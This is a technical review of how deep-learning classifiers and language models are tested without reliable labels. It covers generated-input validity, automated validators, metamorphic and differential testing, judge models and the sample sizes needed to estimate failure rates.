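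People judged an average of 96 per cent of the remaining images valid for MNIST, 81 per cent for SVHN and 88 per cent for ImageNet. Among the valid images, an average of 79 per cent kept their expected label on MNIST and 93 per cent on ImageNet, but only 38 per cent did on SVHN.

For each generator, multiplying the two shares gives the share of reported failures with a valid image and a correct expected label. These appear as "true failures" in the table, where all figures are percentages.

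| Generator | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid images that kept their label | SVHN: true failures | MNIST: true failures | ImageNet: true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77 | 79 | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| DLFuzz | 96 | 50 | 48 | 99 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 90 | 9 | 8 | 58 | 50 |
| Feature Perturbations | 81 | 46 | 37 | 53 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 61 | 9 | 5 | 93 | – |

On SVHN, 90% of Sinvad's images were recognisable house numbers, but only about 8% of its reported failures were true ones (0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08). DeepJanus did slightly worse.

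These percentages leave out the images the researchers dropped. The two assessors disagreed about the validity of 26 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers. Of the other 74, 67 were valid, and about 6 of those kept their label. The share of true failures would be about 32 in 100 if all 26 disputed images were included as true failures, and about 6 in 100 if none were. Sinvad's result is poor in either case, but much less certain than a single figure of 8 per cent suggests.

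A changed label also doesn't prove that the classifier was right. If a 5 has become a 1 and the classifier returns "7", the classifier is still wrong, although the test counts this as an error only because "7" differs from the original label. Riccio and Tonella do not report how often the outputs matched people's new labels, so some of the images that lost their label may still have exposed real errors.

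DLFuzz makes only slight changes, and people found 96 per cent of its house numbers valid, but oddly, half of those had lost their label. SVHN images are small and blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so some seeds may have been hard to read from the start. Human labels for the unaltered seeds would settle this, but the study has none. It also covers only one category per dataset, and a 5 may be easier to turn into something else than a 0, for example.

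Riccio and Tonella think that Sinvad did badly partly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the ranges seen during training. The SVHN and ImageNet results fit this explanation. On MNIST, however, Feature Perturbations preserved 54 per cent of labels, no better than Sinvad's 58 per cent. Staying within the training range makes an image more likely to resemble some digit, but not necessarily the expected one.

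### Newer generative models

Better image generators could, in principle, solve both problems. Maryam and her co-authors tested this by running their search with a VAE, a GAN and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on five tasks. They started from 100 seeds per model and task and tried two initial values of $\delta$. Two people labelled each reported failure, and 364 people took part in total.

The table shows how many reported failures people judged to be both valid and label-preserving at the larger value of $\delta$. When the two assessors disagreed about an image, the researchers did not count it as valid but kept it in the total, so these figures are more conservative than those in the earlier study.

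| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

People confirmed 363 of the 1,104 reported failures, or 33 per cent. The diffusion model had by far the most confirmed failures on CIFAR-10, seven times as many as the GAN, and also the most for both ImageNet categories. It had the fewest on the digit datasets. A tester who counted only misclassifications would have ranked it first on SVHN, where people confirmed 4 of its 95 reported failures.

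The diffusion model is also slow. It took almost two seconds to make a CIFAR-10 image, while the VAE and the GAN each took less than three milliseconds. A search may need thousands of images for each seed.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes to the latent vector reduced validity or label preservation across all the models. With the smaller $\delta$, people confirmed 271 of 715 reported failures, or 38 per cent, only a little more than with the larger $\delta$. But the results differed greatly between tasks. On SVHN, using the larger $\delta$ with the diffusion model raised the number of reported failures from 66 to 95 but lowered the number that people confirmed from 15 to 4.

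One way to make generated images easier to recognise is to keep them closer to the average image. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with Mimicry, a generator that blends the latent vectors of two categories until the classifier's output changes. They moved each latent vector $w$ towards the average latent vector $\bar{w}$:

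$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. On MNIST, lowering $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of images that people accepted from 44 to 80 per cent. The average perceptual distance between accepted images, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the share of accepted images rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

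Each setting had a target of 25 images, so accepted images rose from 11 to 20 on MNIST and from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain could easily be chance. The people who checked the images also saw only those that had passed an automatic filter, which required, among other things, that the classifier under test had confidently returned the intended category for the image before blending. Mimicry also looks for images on the border between two categories, which people may find hard to classify too.

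Some comparisons of generators do not ask people what the generated images show. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares Sinvad with three other generators on four measures: defect detection rate, attack success rate, perceptual distance from the seed and size of the perturbation. All 100 house numbers that Sinvad produced in Riccio and Tonella's study would count as successful attacks on the second measure.

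### Validators that compare images with the training data

Having people check every image is expensive, so researchers have built automated validators, programs that accept or reject generated images. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each contains a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. The VAE compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually less accurately if the image is unlike its training data. The validator rejects an image if the reconstruction is poor enough.

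The two set their thresholds differently. DAIV requires a second dataset of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing if the task is to recognise digits, and uses the threshold that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle, designed to monitor self-driving cars, sets its threshold from the training data alone.

The validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated images on average and agreed with people's judgements of validity 78 per cent of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people found most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often, 88 per cent of the time when averaged in the same way.

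The validators' errors show what they respond to. MNIST digits always have a black background, and DeepXplore often makes it lighter. People could easily read most of these digits, but DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people judged valid and accepted all 18 that they judged invalid. On SVHN, DeepJanus produced plain black-and-white drawings of digits. People judged 46 of 76 valid, but DAIV rejected all of them.

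ImageNet photographs are so varied that a VAE trained on them learns to reconstruct almost any image. Both validators accepted every generated ImageNet image, including some from Sinvad that people said showed no real object.

Neither validator checks the label. Both accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, the same images for which the expected label was usually wrong.

### Do invalid inputs inflate coverage?

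In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) developed DAIV and used it to examine images from coverage-guided generators. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks that classify MNIST or SVHN digits. By DAIV's criterion, an average of 42 per cent of the tests were invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic.

In one MNIST network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, and the first 100 invalid images activated 35. The two sets together activated 42, so adding the invalid images raised neuron coverage from 69.2 to 80.8 per cent. Dola and colleagues made similar comparisons for all eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria. In 72 per cent of cases, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones.

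In ordinary software, a separate part of the program usually checks for invalid inputs, so tests with such inputs mainly exercise that part. But a neural network runs an invalid image through the same neurons as a valid one. A generator that aims for high coverage may therefore tend to produce meaningless images.

No person judged the images in this study, though, so they were not necessarily meaningless. DAIV classed between 36 and 46 per cent of DLFuzz's images as invalid for three of the MNIST networks. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the figure rose to 100 per cent for all four networks. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, whenever the two people assessing one of DLFuzz's MNIST images agreed, they judged it valid. The figure of 42 per cent is better read as the share of tests classed as unusual using one particular VAE. The study still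 supports a weaker claim about coverage, that images unlike the training data can raise it whether or not people can read them.

Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for misclassified images that were similar to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. "Valid" again means that the VAE accepted the image. Such a search would avoid the lightened digits that people can read but the network gets wrong.

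### A validator trained on human judgements

In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator on people's answers instead. They took the images and human judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study and expanded the ImageNet part from 80 images to 480, with 96 more people judging them. DeepNaqqal replaces the last layers of VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, with new ones that return "valid" or "invalid". Training changes only the new layers. The researchers used 70 per cent of the images for training and the rest for testing.

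They compared DeepNaqqal with six other validators, including GPT-5.1, which received a definition of validity and one image at a time. Another validator, DeepSVDD, rejects images that lie too far from the centre of the training data in a network's internal representation. The table shows how often some of these validators agreed with people. The last row gives the score of a program that accepts every image, based on the counts in Riccio and Tonella's study.

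| Validator | MNIST (%) | SVHN (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| Accept every image | 96 | 81 | – |

DeepNaqqal had the highest agreement on all three datasets. On MNIST and SVHN, it was also the only one in the table that did better than accepting every input, by about two and five percentage points respectively. GPT-5.1 rejected too many valid digits. In a separate test on DLFuzz's MNIST images, all of which people had found valid, it agreed with them only 26.3 per cent of the time.

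Overall agreement is a weak measure when so few images are invalid. People rejected only 19 of the 478 MNIST images on which they agreed, and 18 of the 19 came from DeepXplore. The test portion therefore contains about six invalid images. Testers need to know what share of the invalid images a validator catches, which cannot be worked out from a score of 98 per cent.

The researchers also tested DeepNaqqal on new generators by leaving one generator at a time out of its training. Its average agreement was 96.0 per cent on MNIST and 81.9 per cent on SVHN, while accepting every image would have given 95.9 and 80.9 per cent. On ImageNet, DeepNaqqal scored 92.9 per cent and DAIV 93.9. The researchers conclude that DeepNaqqal generalises well to new generators, but on these figures it was hardly more useful for them than having no validator.

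### Where the human labels go

DAIV and SelfOracle need no human judgements of validity, but they measure similarity to the training data, and finding out how far this differs from validity took 220 people. DeepNaqqal is closer to what testers want because it learned from answers that people supplied. People therefore still have to provide labels, but for the validator's training set instead of the generated tests.

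A validator can save a lot of work, because once two people have judged each of a few hundred images, it can process any number of new ones. When DeepNaqqal was trained on only a tenth of the training images, its agreement with people fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points. That is encouraging, although agreement could not have fallen far on MNIST, where accepting every image already gives 96 per cent agreement.

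The saving depends on the new images resembling the ones people judged. The results suggest that testers using a new generator should have people judge at least some of its images. DeepNaqqal's training also copies labels, as test generators do. When the training set has too few examples of some kind, the program crops, rotates or slightly recolours an existing image and gives the copy the same judgement of validity. The researchers used only mild changes because they knew stronger ones could make the copied judgement wrong.

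Even a perfect validator of this kind would not solve the larger problem on SVHN, because it would accept the 67 valid house numbers from Sinvad, about 61 of which no longer showed the expected digit. To catch these, a program would have to work out which digit a person would read in each image. The classifier under test performs the same task, so the program would also need labelled images for training and testing.

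## Judging outputs without labels: comparing models and checking relations

A tester can prove that a model made a mistake without knowing the correct answer, by finding two outputs that cannot both be right. This is the best argument against the claim that testing needs labels. A person still has to use their knowledge to write a general rule, but they write it once, and a program can then check it on any number of inputs, including those from live use, where no labels exist. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) argues that one well-chosen rule can generate millions of tests and almost certainly costs less than labelling a fraction of them, and points to deployments at Meta, NASA and Google.

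### Two outputs that cannot both be right

Differential testing, which DeepXplore uses, runs several models on the same input $x$ and reports a failure if any two outputs $f_i(x)$ and $f_j(x)$ differ. If $x$ has exactly one correct answer, a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong.

Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, needs only one model but several related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

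$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2$$

The test uses a rule that if the inputs satisfy the relation $R_i$, the outputs should satisfy the relation $R_o$. The tester changes a source input so that the original and changed versions satisfy $R_i$, runs the model on both, and reports a failure if the outputs do not satisfy $R_o$. If the correct answers obey the rule and the outputs break it, at least one output is wrong.

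Fog should barely change the angle at which a network steers a car, so a test can assume that the ideal angle is the same with and without fog. If any angle within 3 degrees of the ideal is acceptable, two acceptable outputs can differ by at most 6 degrees. If the network returns 1 degree for a clear picture and 9 degrees for the same picture with fog, at least one output is unacceptable. But if the road is straight, so that the ideal angle is 0, a network that returns 9 degrees for both pictures passes the test even though both outputs are unacceptable.

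One relation for testing translation programs is that replacing a word in the input with a synonym should not change the meaning of the output. For example, the French translation of "The shop will start selling tickets at noon" should keep the same meaning if "begin" replaces "start". If one translation has noon and the other midnight, at least one is wrong. But French has several verbs for "begin", so a tester who compares the translations word for word will get false alarms. The rule can also fail because synonyms are not always interchangeable: "begin" cannot replace "start" in "start the car".

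Even when a relation always holds for the correct function, wrong functions can satisfy it too. The squaring function satisfies $f(cx) = c^2 f(x)$ for every number $c$, but so do $3x^2$ and the function that always returns zero. A single correct value, $f(1) = 1$, rules out all the alternatives. The relation then determines the answer for every other input, but $f(1)$ must be known independently. Nobody has found relations nearly this strong for recognising objects in photographs.

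### Mistakes that models share

Suppose two models each err on 10 per cent of inputs, and on 8 per cent they give the same wrong answer. On the inputs that only one model gets wrong, the other is right:

| Share of inputs (%) | Model A | Model B | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Right | Right | Agree |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Agree |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Disagree |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Disagree |

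The models disagree on 4 per cent of inputs. Each model is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, but the disagreements reveal only 2 percentage points of that, and the tester still doesn't know which model is wrong in each case. Both models are wrong on the other 8 per cent, so when they agree, they are wrong 8.3 per cent of the time (8 of every 96 inputs). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs, and they would disagree on at least 18 per cent. Differential testing therefore works best with models that fail for different reasons, but models trained on the same data often fail for the same reasons.

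When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. In the example, the disagreement rate is 4 per cent and the error rates add up to 20 per cent.

Adding a third model allows a majority vote, which can settle some disagreements but cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share. Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, measured the effect in 2020 on a network that classifies MNIST digits. He hid the labels and treated the majority answer of this network and two others as correct, using the tested network's answer if all three differed. In each of five runs on 20,000 digits, the network's accuracy was 98.5 or 98.6 per cent according to the vote, but about 96 per cent according to the hidden labels. The vote counted about 290 failures instead of about 800, so it missed at least 500.

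Guerriero also proposed an oracle built from rules, which estimated the accuracy at 92.0 to 92.6 per cent. He prefers this estimate because an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. But the rules flagged almost twice as many failures as there were, so nearly half of those flagged must have been false alarms. The rules also depended on labels. Some rules came from the labelled training set, others came from a program trained on 2,500 outputs already marked right or wrong, and the simplest required knowing whether the digit was below 5.

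### Which model people side with

An experiment by Reznik and colleagues gives little support for trusting the better model when two models disagree. In it, 60 people judged 1,008 images that robust ImageNet classifiers had classified differently.

The researchers assigned each of two classifiers a different category, such as "lion" and "garbage truck", then searched the latent space of BigGAN for an image that each classifier placed in its assigned category with high probability. They repeated this for all six pairs of four classifiers. People sided with a given classifier between 42.1 and 57.9 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and no pair differed significantly from an even split.

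The four classifiers had to match people's choices 50 per cent of the time on average, but the design did not force each of them to be near 50. If one had matched 86 per cent of the time, the other three would have averaged 38. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, and that classifier matched between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent of the simulated choices. The design therefore does not explain why none of the four did much better than the others with real people.

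The 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, so comparing them would flag many of these images. More accurate or more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link. A tester could not have settled the disagreements by picking the model with the best benchmark score.

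Some of the images showed shapes that were hard to name, and people had to choose one of the two categories even if they saw neither. In a real test, both classifiers could be wrong about such an image.

### Steering in rain and fog

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic testing to three steering networks that had placed well in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The program blurred and rotated road pictures, changed their brightness and contrast, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. It gave priority to combinations of these changes that raised neuron coverage.

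They started from the rule that the angle for the altered picture, $\theta_t$, should equal the angle for the original, $\theta_o$. But a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so this rule would produce many false alarms. They replaced it with

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the angle a human driver chose, $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation too, but it compares the output with a human label copied from the seed. The network's output for the original picture enters only through the average error, and calculating that average also requires labels. In return, the check can catch a network that steers equally badly in clear weather and in fog, which the original rule would miss.

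With $\lambda = 5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog errors. These counts depend heavily on the tolerance $\lambda$. DeepTest reported 9,018 fog errors and 6,133 rain errors with $\lambda = 1$, but 2,801 and 63 with $\lambda = 10$. Tian and colleagues give Rambo's mean squared error as 0.05 and scale angles so that 1 means 25 degrees. If we take both at face value, $\lambda = 5$ lets Rambo deviate from the human driver by 12.5 degrees before the test counts an error.

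Some changes to a picture also change the correct angle. If the program rotates a picture by 30 degrees, someone has to look at the result to say how the car should steer. To exclude such cases, Tian and colleagues kept a simple alteration only if the network's average error on the altered pictures, measured against the seeds' labels, stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter also excludes alterations that leave the correct angle unchanged but make the network fail on most pictures, and a tester would want to know about those failures. They did not apply the filter to rain and fog.

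The researchers then looked through the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. That is a good result for a test that runs without supervision, but the researchers developed the tool themselves and describe their inspection as subjective and approximate.

### A search for failures without ground truth

The search by Attaoui and Pastore for failures in a network that maps Martian terrain, called ORBIT, replaces the correct answer with one of four signals:

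- Flipping compares the mirrored output for a picture with the output for the mirrored picture.
- Noise compares the outputs before and after the addition of faint random noise.
- Surprise uses the distance-based score that also underlies surprise coverage.
- Uncertainty runs the network five times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

The search changes the position and direction of a simulated rover, uses a GAN to make the view realistic, and keeps varied images with promising scores. The researchers compared each version with random selection and with DESIGNATE, their earlier search that uses correct terrain maps.

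They measured the network's performance by overlap. For each type of terrain, this is the area that both the network and the correct map assign to that type, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The score is the average over all types, and 1 is perfect. In the first column below, a lower score means the search found worse failures. The second column gives the score on real Mars pictures after the researchers added the images to the training data, so higher is better. The original network scored 0.44 on those pictures.

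| Search guided by | Median overlap on the images found | Median overlap on real pictures after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Correct maps (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Comparing a network's outputs for original and mirrored landscapes found failures at least as severe as those found with correct maps, while using the network's uncertainty did little better than chance. Attaoui and Pastore suggest a convincing reason, which is that the correct map of a mirrored landscape is the mirror image of the original's correct map, so if the two outputs aren't mirror images, at least one is wrong. Uncertainty gives no such guarantee, because a network can be uncertain about a correct output or confident in a wrong one.

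These results come from one network, and the search relied partly on labels. The researchers first trained the network further on flipped or noisy pictures to make flipping and noise useful signals. In the table's comparison, the GAN also made its images from the simulator's correct terrain maps. A second version that used ordinary simulator pictures instead reached similar search scores and covered the same kinds of scene. However, its images might not match the maps, so the researchers could not measure how wrong the network was on them.

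ORBIT also finds suspicious images without determining whether the network's outputs for them are correct. It saves work by choosing which images people should label. Attaoui and Pastore recommend that engineers group similar images and work out the correct answer for a few in each group, perhaps five. For retraining, they suggest labelling every image by hand.

### Metamorphic tests of language models

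Labels and relations are both harder to use with language models, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They ran about 561,000 tests on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging sentiment, identifying how two people or things are related, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

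In one test, GPT-4 answered that a description of a man playing music neither implied nor contradicted the claim that he was performing. After a paraphrase, it answered that the claim followed. The two answers can't both be right, but the researchers had to reason about the sentences themselves to find out which was wrong. They decided that the first answer was right because the man could be playing at home.

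On average, the models violated a relation in 18 per cent of tests. The datasets had labels for the original inputs, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the first answer in each test was right. The table gives percentages of all tests, and these percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| | Original answer matches its label (%) | Original answer does not match (%) |
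|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53 | 27 |
| Relation violated | 11 | 10 |

The original answer was wrong in 37 per cent of tests, and in almost three-quarters of these (27 per cent of all tests) the relation still held. Models often made the same mistake on both versions of the input, so metamorphic tests miss many failures that a labelled test set finds. In another 11 per cent of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Many of these cases point to errors on the altered input, which a tester checking only the labelled originals would never see.

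Ambiguous labels may account for part of the 27 per cent. On the task of naming relations, 87 per cent of original answers did not match the label, but many of them were probably acceptable, since two people can be related in several ways. The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another allows only three answers, and there the relation being checked still held for about four-fifths of the wrong original answers. Ambiguous labels therefore do not explain the overall pattern.

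The researchers also inspected 967 violations by hand and judged about 62 per cent to be real faults. False alarms arose most often because the program had changed the input too much or too little. For instance, it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still required the same answer. The 62 per cent gives equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, so multiplying it by the 18 per cent would not give the rate of real failures.

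Rerunning a failed test does not separate real faults from false alarms. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests nine times, 21 per cent of the confirmed faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46 per cent of the false alarms caused by badly changed inputs. These false alarms can recur because every run uses the same damaged input, such as a question whose meaning was destroyed by a misspelling.

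Terragni, who took part in the study, recommends using such tests to compare versions of a system. If the failure rate rises after a change to the model or its instructions, something has probably got worse, even if some of the failures are false alarms. This is reasonable provided that false alarms stay about as common as before. A falling failure rate is weaker evidence of improvement, because the new version may be repeating its mistakes more consistently.

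### Models as judges

A tester can use one model, called a judge model, to assess whether another model's output is acceptable. The judge can assess a single answer without a second input or a rule, and it can allow for different wordings. The tester then relies on the judge's accuracy.

Metamorphic tests of free text already use a simple automatic judge. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were in meaning. They counted answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent and those below 0.4 as different, limits they chose by examining pairs of answers by hand. The limits kept 75 per cent of the real faults in that preliminary sample, and the researchers accepted the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms. Even so, 31 per cent of the false alarms in question answering arose because answers with the same meaning, such as "unknown" and a similar reply, were not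 scored as equivalent.

Larger models also make mistakes as judges. As a validator, GPT-5.1's judgments differed from people's on more than a fifth of the generated digits. The rate may be higher or lower for a model that judges written answers.

How much a judge's errors matter depends on how often the system under test fails. If the system errs on a share $e$ of inputs, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the wrong outputs and a share $a$ of the right ones, it reports a failure rate of

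$$e\,s + (1 - e)\,a$$

A judge with fixed accuracy becomes less useful as the system it checks improves. Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect outputs, so that $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$. If the system errs on 10 per cent of inputs, the judge flags 18 per cent of outputs as wrong, and half of the flagged outputs are correct. If the system errs on only 2 per cent, the judge flags 11.6 per cent, and about 84 per cent of the flagged outputs are correct.

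A judge that makes many of the same mistakes as the system has the opposite fault. Suppose that model B from the earlier example judges model A by answering each question itself and flagging any difference. A is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and B catches only a fifth of those errors. B's verdicts are still right on 90 per cent of inputs, but a judge that approved every output would do equally well. As with validators, a tester therefore needs enough wrong outputs, labelled by people, to measure what share of them the judge catches.

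## From failures found to a failure rate: how many labels are needed

A count of failures found by searching is not a failure rate, because a longer search can find more failures in the same network. Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer produced 163,327 corner cases for an MNIST network that had classified 98.6 per cent of the original test images correctly.

Operational accuracy is the probability that the network is right about an input drawn from actual use:

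$$A = P_{x \sim \text{use}}\big[f(x) = O(x)\big]$$

The failure rate is $1 - A$. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, point out that coverage scores and counts of exposed errors indicate it only indirectly. Accuracy on a benchmark can also be misleading. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, reduced the resolution of ImageNet's test images, as a cheaper camera might, and the accuracy of one well-known network fell from 72.7 to 63.3 per cent.

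Organisations that use a network can often collect plenty of inputs, but not the correct answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to check a network it has bought on its own patients. The hospital can gather many scans, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient is ill whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the hospital that supplied the labelled data, half the patients were ill. A shadow appeared on 90 per cent of scans of ill patients and 30 per cent of scans of healthy ones, so the classifier was right for 80 per cent of patients.

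At a second hospital, 36 scans in 100 show a shadow, and nobody has checked who is ill. At least two explanations fit:

- A shadow means what it meant before. At the first hospital, 75 per cent of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5 per cent of those without one were healthy. If this still holds, the classifier is right for 27 of the 36 patients with a shadow and 56 of the 64 without, or 83 per cent.
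- The illness is rarer but looks the same. If 10 patients in 100 are ill, 9 of them have a shadow, and so do 27 of the 90 healthy patients, which again makes 36. The classifier is right for 9 ill patients and 63 healthy ones, or 72 per cent.

The scans and outputs are the same in both cases, so a program that receives nothing else must return the same estimate for both. That estimate is off by at least 5.5 points in one of them.

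*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if they also determine how likely each answer is for every new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. In the hospital example, assuming either the first explanation (covariate shift) or the second (label shift) would be enough to determine the accuracy, but we can't tell from the unlabelled scans which one is true.

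The correct answers for photographs mostly can't shift like this, because a photograph of a crane shows a crane wherever someone took it. But a tester who knows that the answer is fixed may still not know what it is. The first explanation also gives an estimate only if the labelled data include inputs like the new ones.

### Estimates from confidence and from agreement

The proof rules out a method that always works, but a method may still work on the changes that usually happen. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

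1. Run the network on labelled data from the original source and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of those inputs falls.
3. Estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new inputs below that threshold.

If the network gets 20 per cent of the labelled inputs wrong, and 20 per cent of the labelled inputs have a confidence below 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If 30 per cent of the new inputs fall below 0.65, the estimated error rate is 30 per cent. The method assumes only that the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate when the data change. The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the network gets wrong.

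This often works well. With a related score that uses all of the network's probabilities, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected ImageNet photographs and 3.9 points on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The error was larger, between 6.6 and 18.3 points, on four datasets in which familiar categories contained kinds of object that were missing from the training data. Averaging the network's confidence instead gave errors of 21.6 to 29.9 points on those datasets. Networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar objects, and the threshold method counts every such mistake above the threshold as a correct answer.

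Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead. Earlier research had found that when many networks are tested on both original and new data, their two accuracies often lie close to a straight line, after a transformation with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

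Finding $a$ and $b$ this way requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree, which can be calculated without labels, often follows nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data. This assumes that agreement and accuracy change together, although they are not the same, since networks can agree because they share a mistake.

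On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line predicts 88.6 per cent accuracy for a model that scored 95 per cent on the original set. The line fitted with labels predicts 87.9 per cent. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 points on datasets where agreement follows a line. Testers can check whether it does without labels, so they can tell when to distrust the estimate. On photographs from wildlife cameras and images of cancer tissue, agreement followed no clear line, and the estimates were off by about 5 points.

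However, one of their datasets passes this check and still gives a poor estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another new version, agreement lies almost perfectly on a line, but its slope is 0.839, while the slope for accuracy is 0.768. For a network with 95 per cent accuracy on the old test set, the agreement line gives 87.6 per cent on the new one and the accuracy line gives 83.5. The estimates for this dataset were off by 3.93 points on average, an error that could not be detected without labels.

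### The cost of a random sample

A tester who labels a random sample of inputs from actual use needs no assumption of this kind. If the true failure rate is $p$, the number of labels $n$ needed to estimate it to within $d$ with 95 per cent confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a failure rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0004$, or about 864 labels. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many, about 3,460. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 864 labels are enough for either a hundred thousand scans or ten million.

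Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that 30 examples make a large sample. With 30 labels and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself.

Measuring a low failure rate takes many labels. Estimating a rate of 1 per cent to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1 per cent to within 0.02 points takes about 96,000. Showing only that the rate is below some limit takes fewer. If a network gets all of 300 randomly chosen inputs right, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 1 per cent of inputs.

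### Samples that represent the data better

Testers can use fewer labels by dividing the inputs into groups with different failure rates and sampling from each. Suppose a network is confident about 80 per cent of inputs and fails on 2 per cent of those, and it fails on 42 per cent of the rest. The overall failure rate is again 10 per cent. If the tester samples each group in proportion to its size, about 620 labels are needed instead of 864. If the tester labels a larger share of the uncertain inputs than of the confident ones, because their outcomes are harder to predict, about 430 are enough. In both cases the tester calculates a failure rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all inputs.

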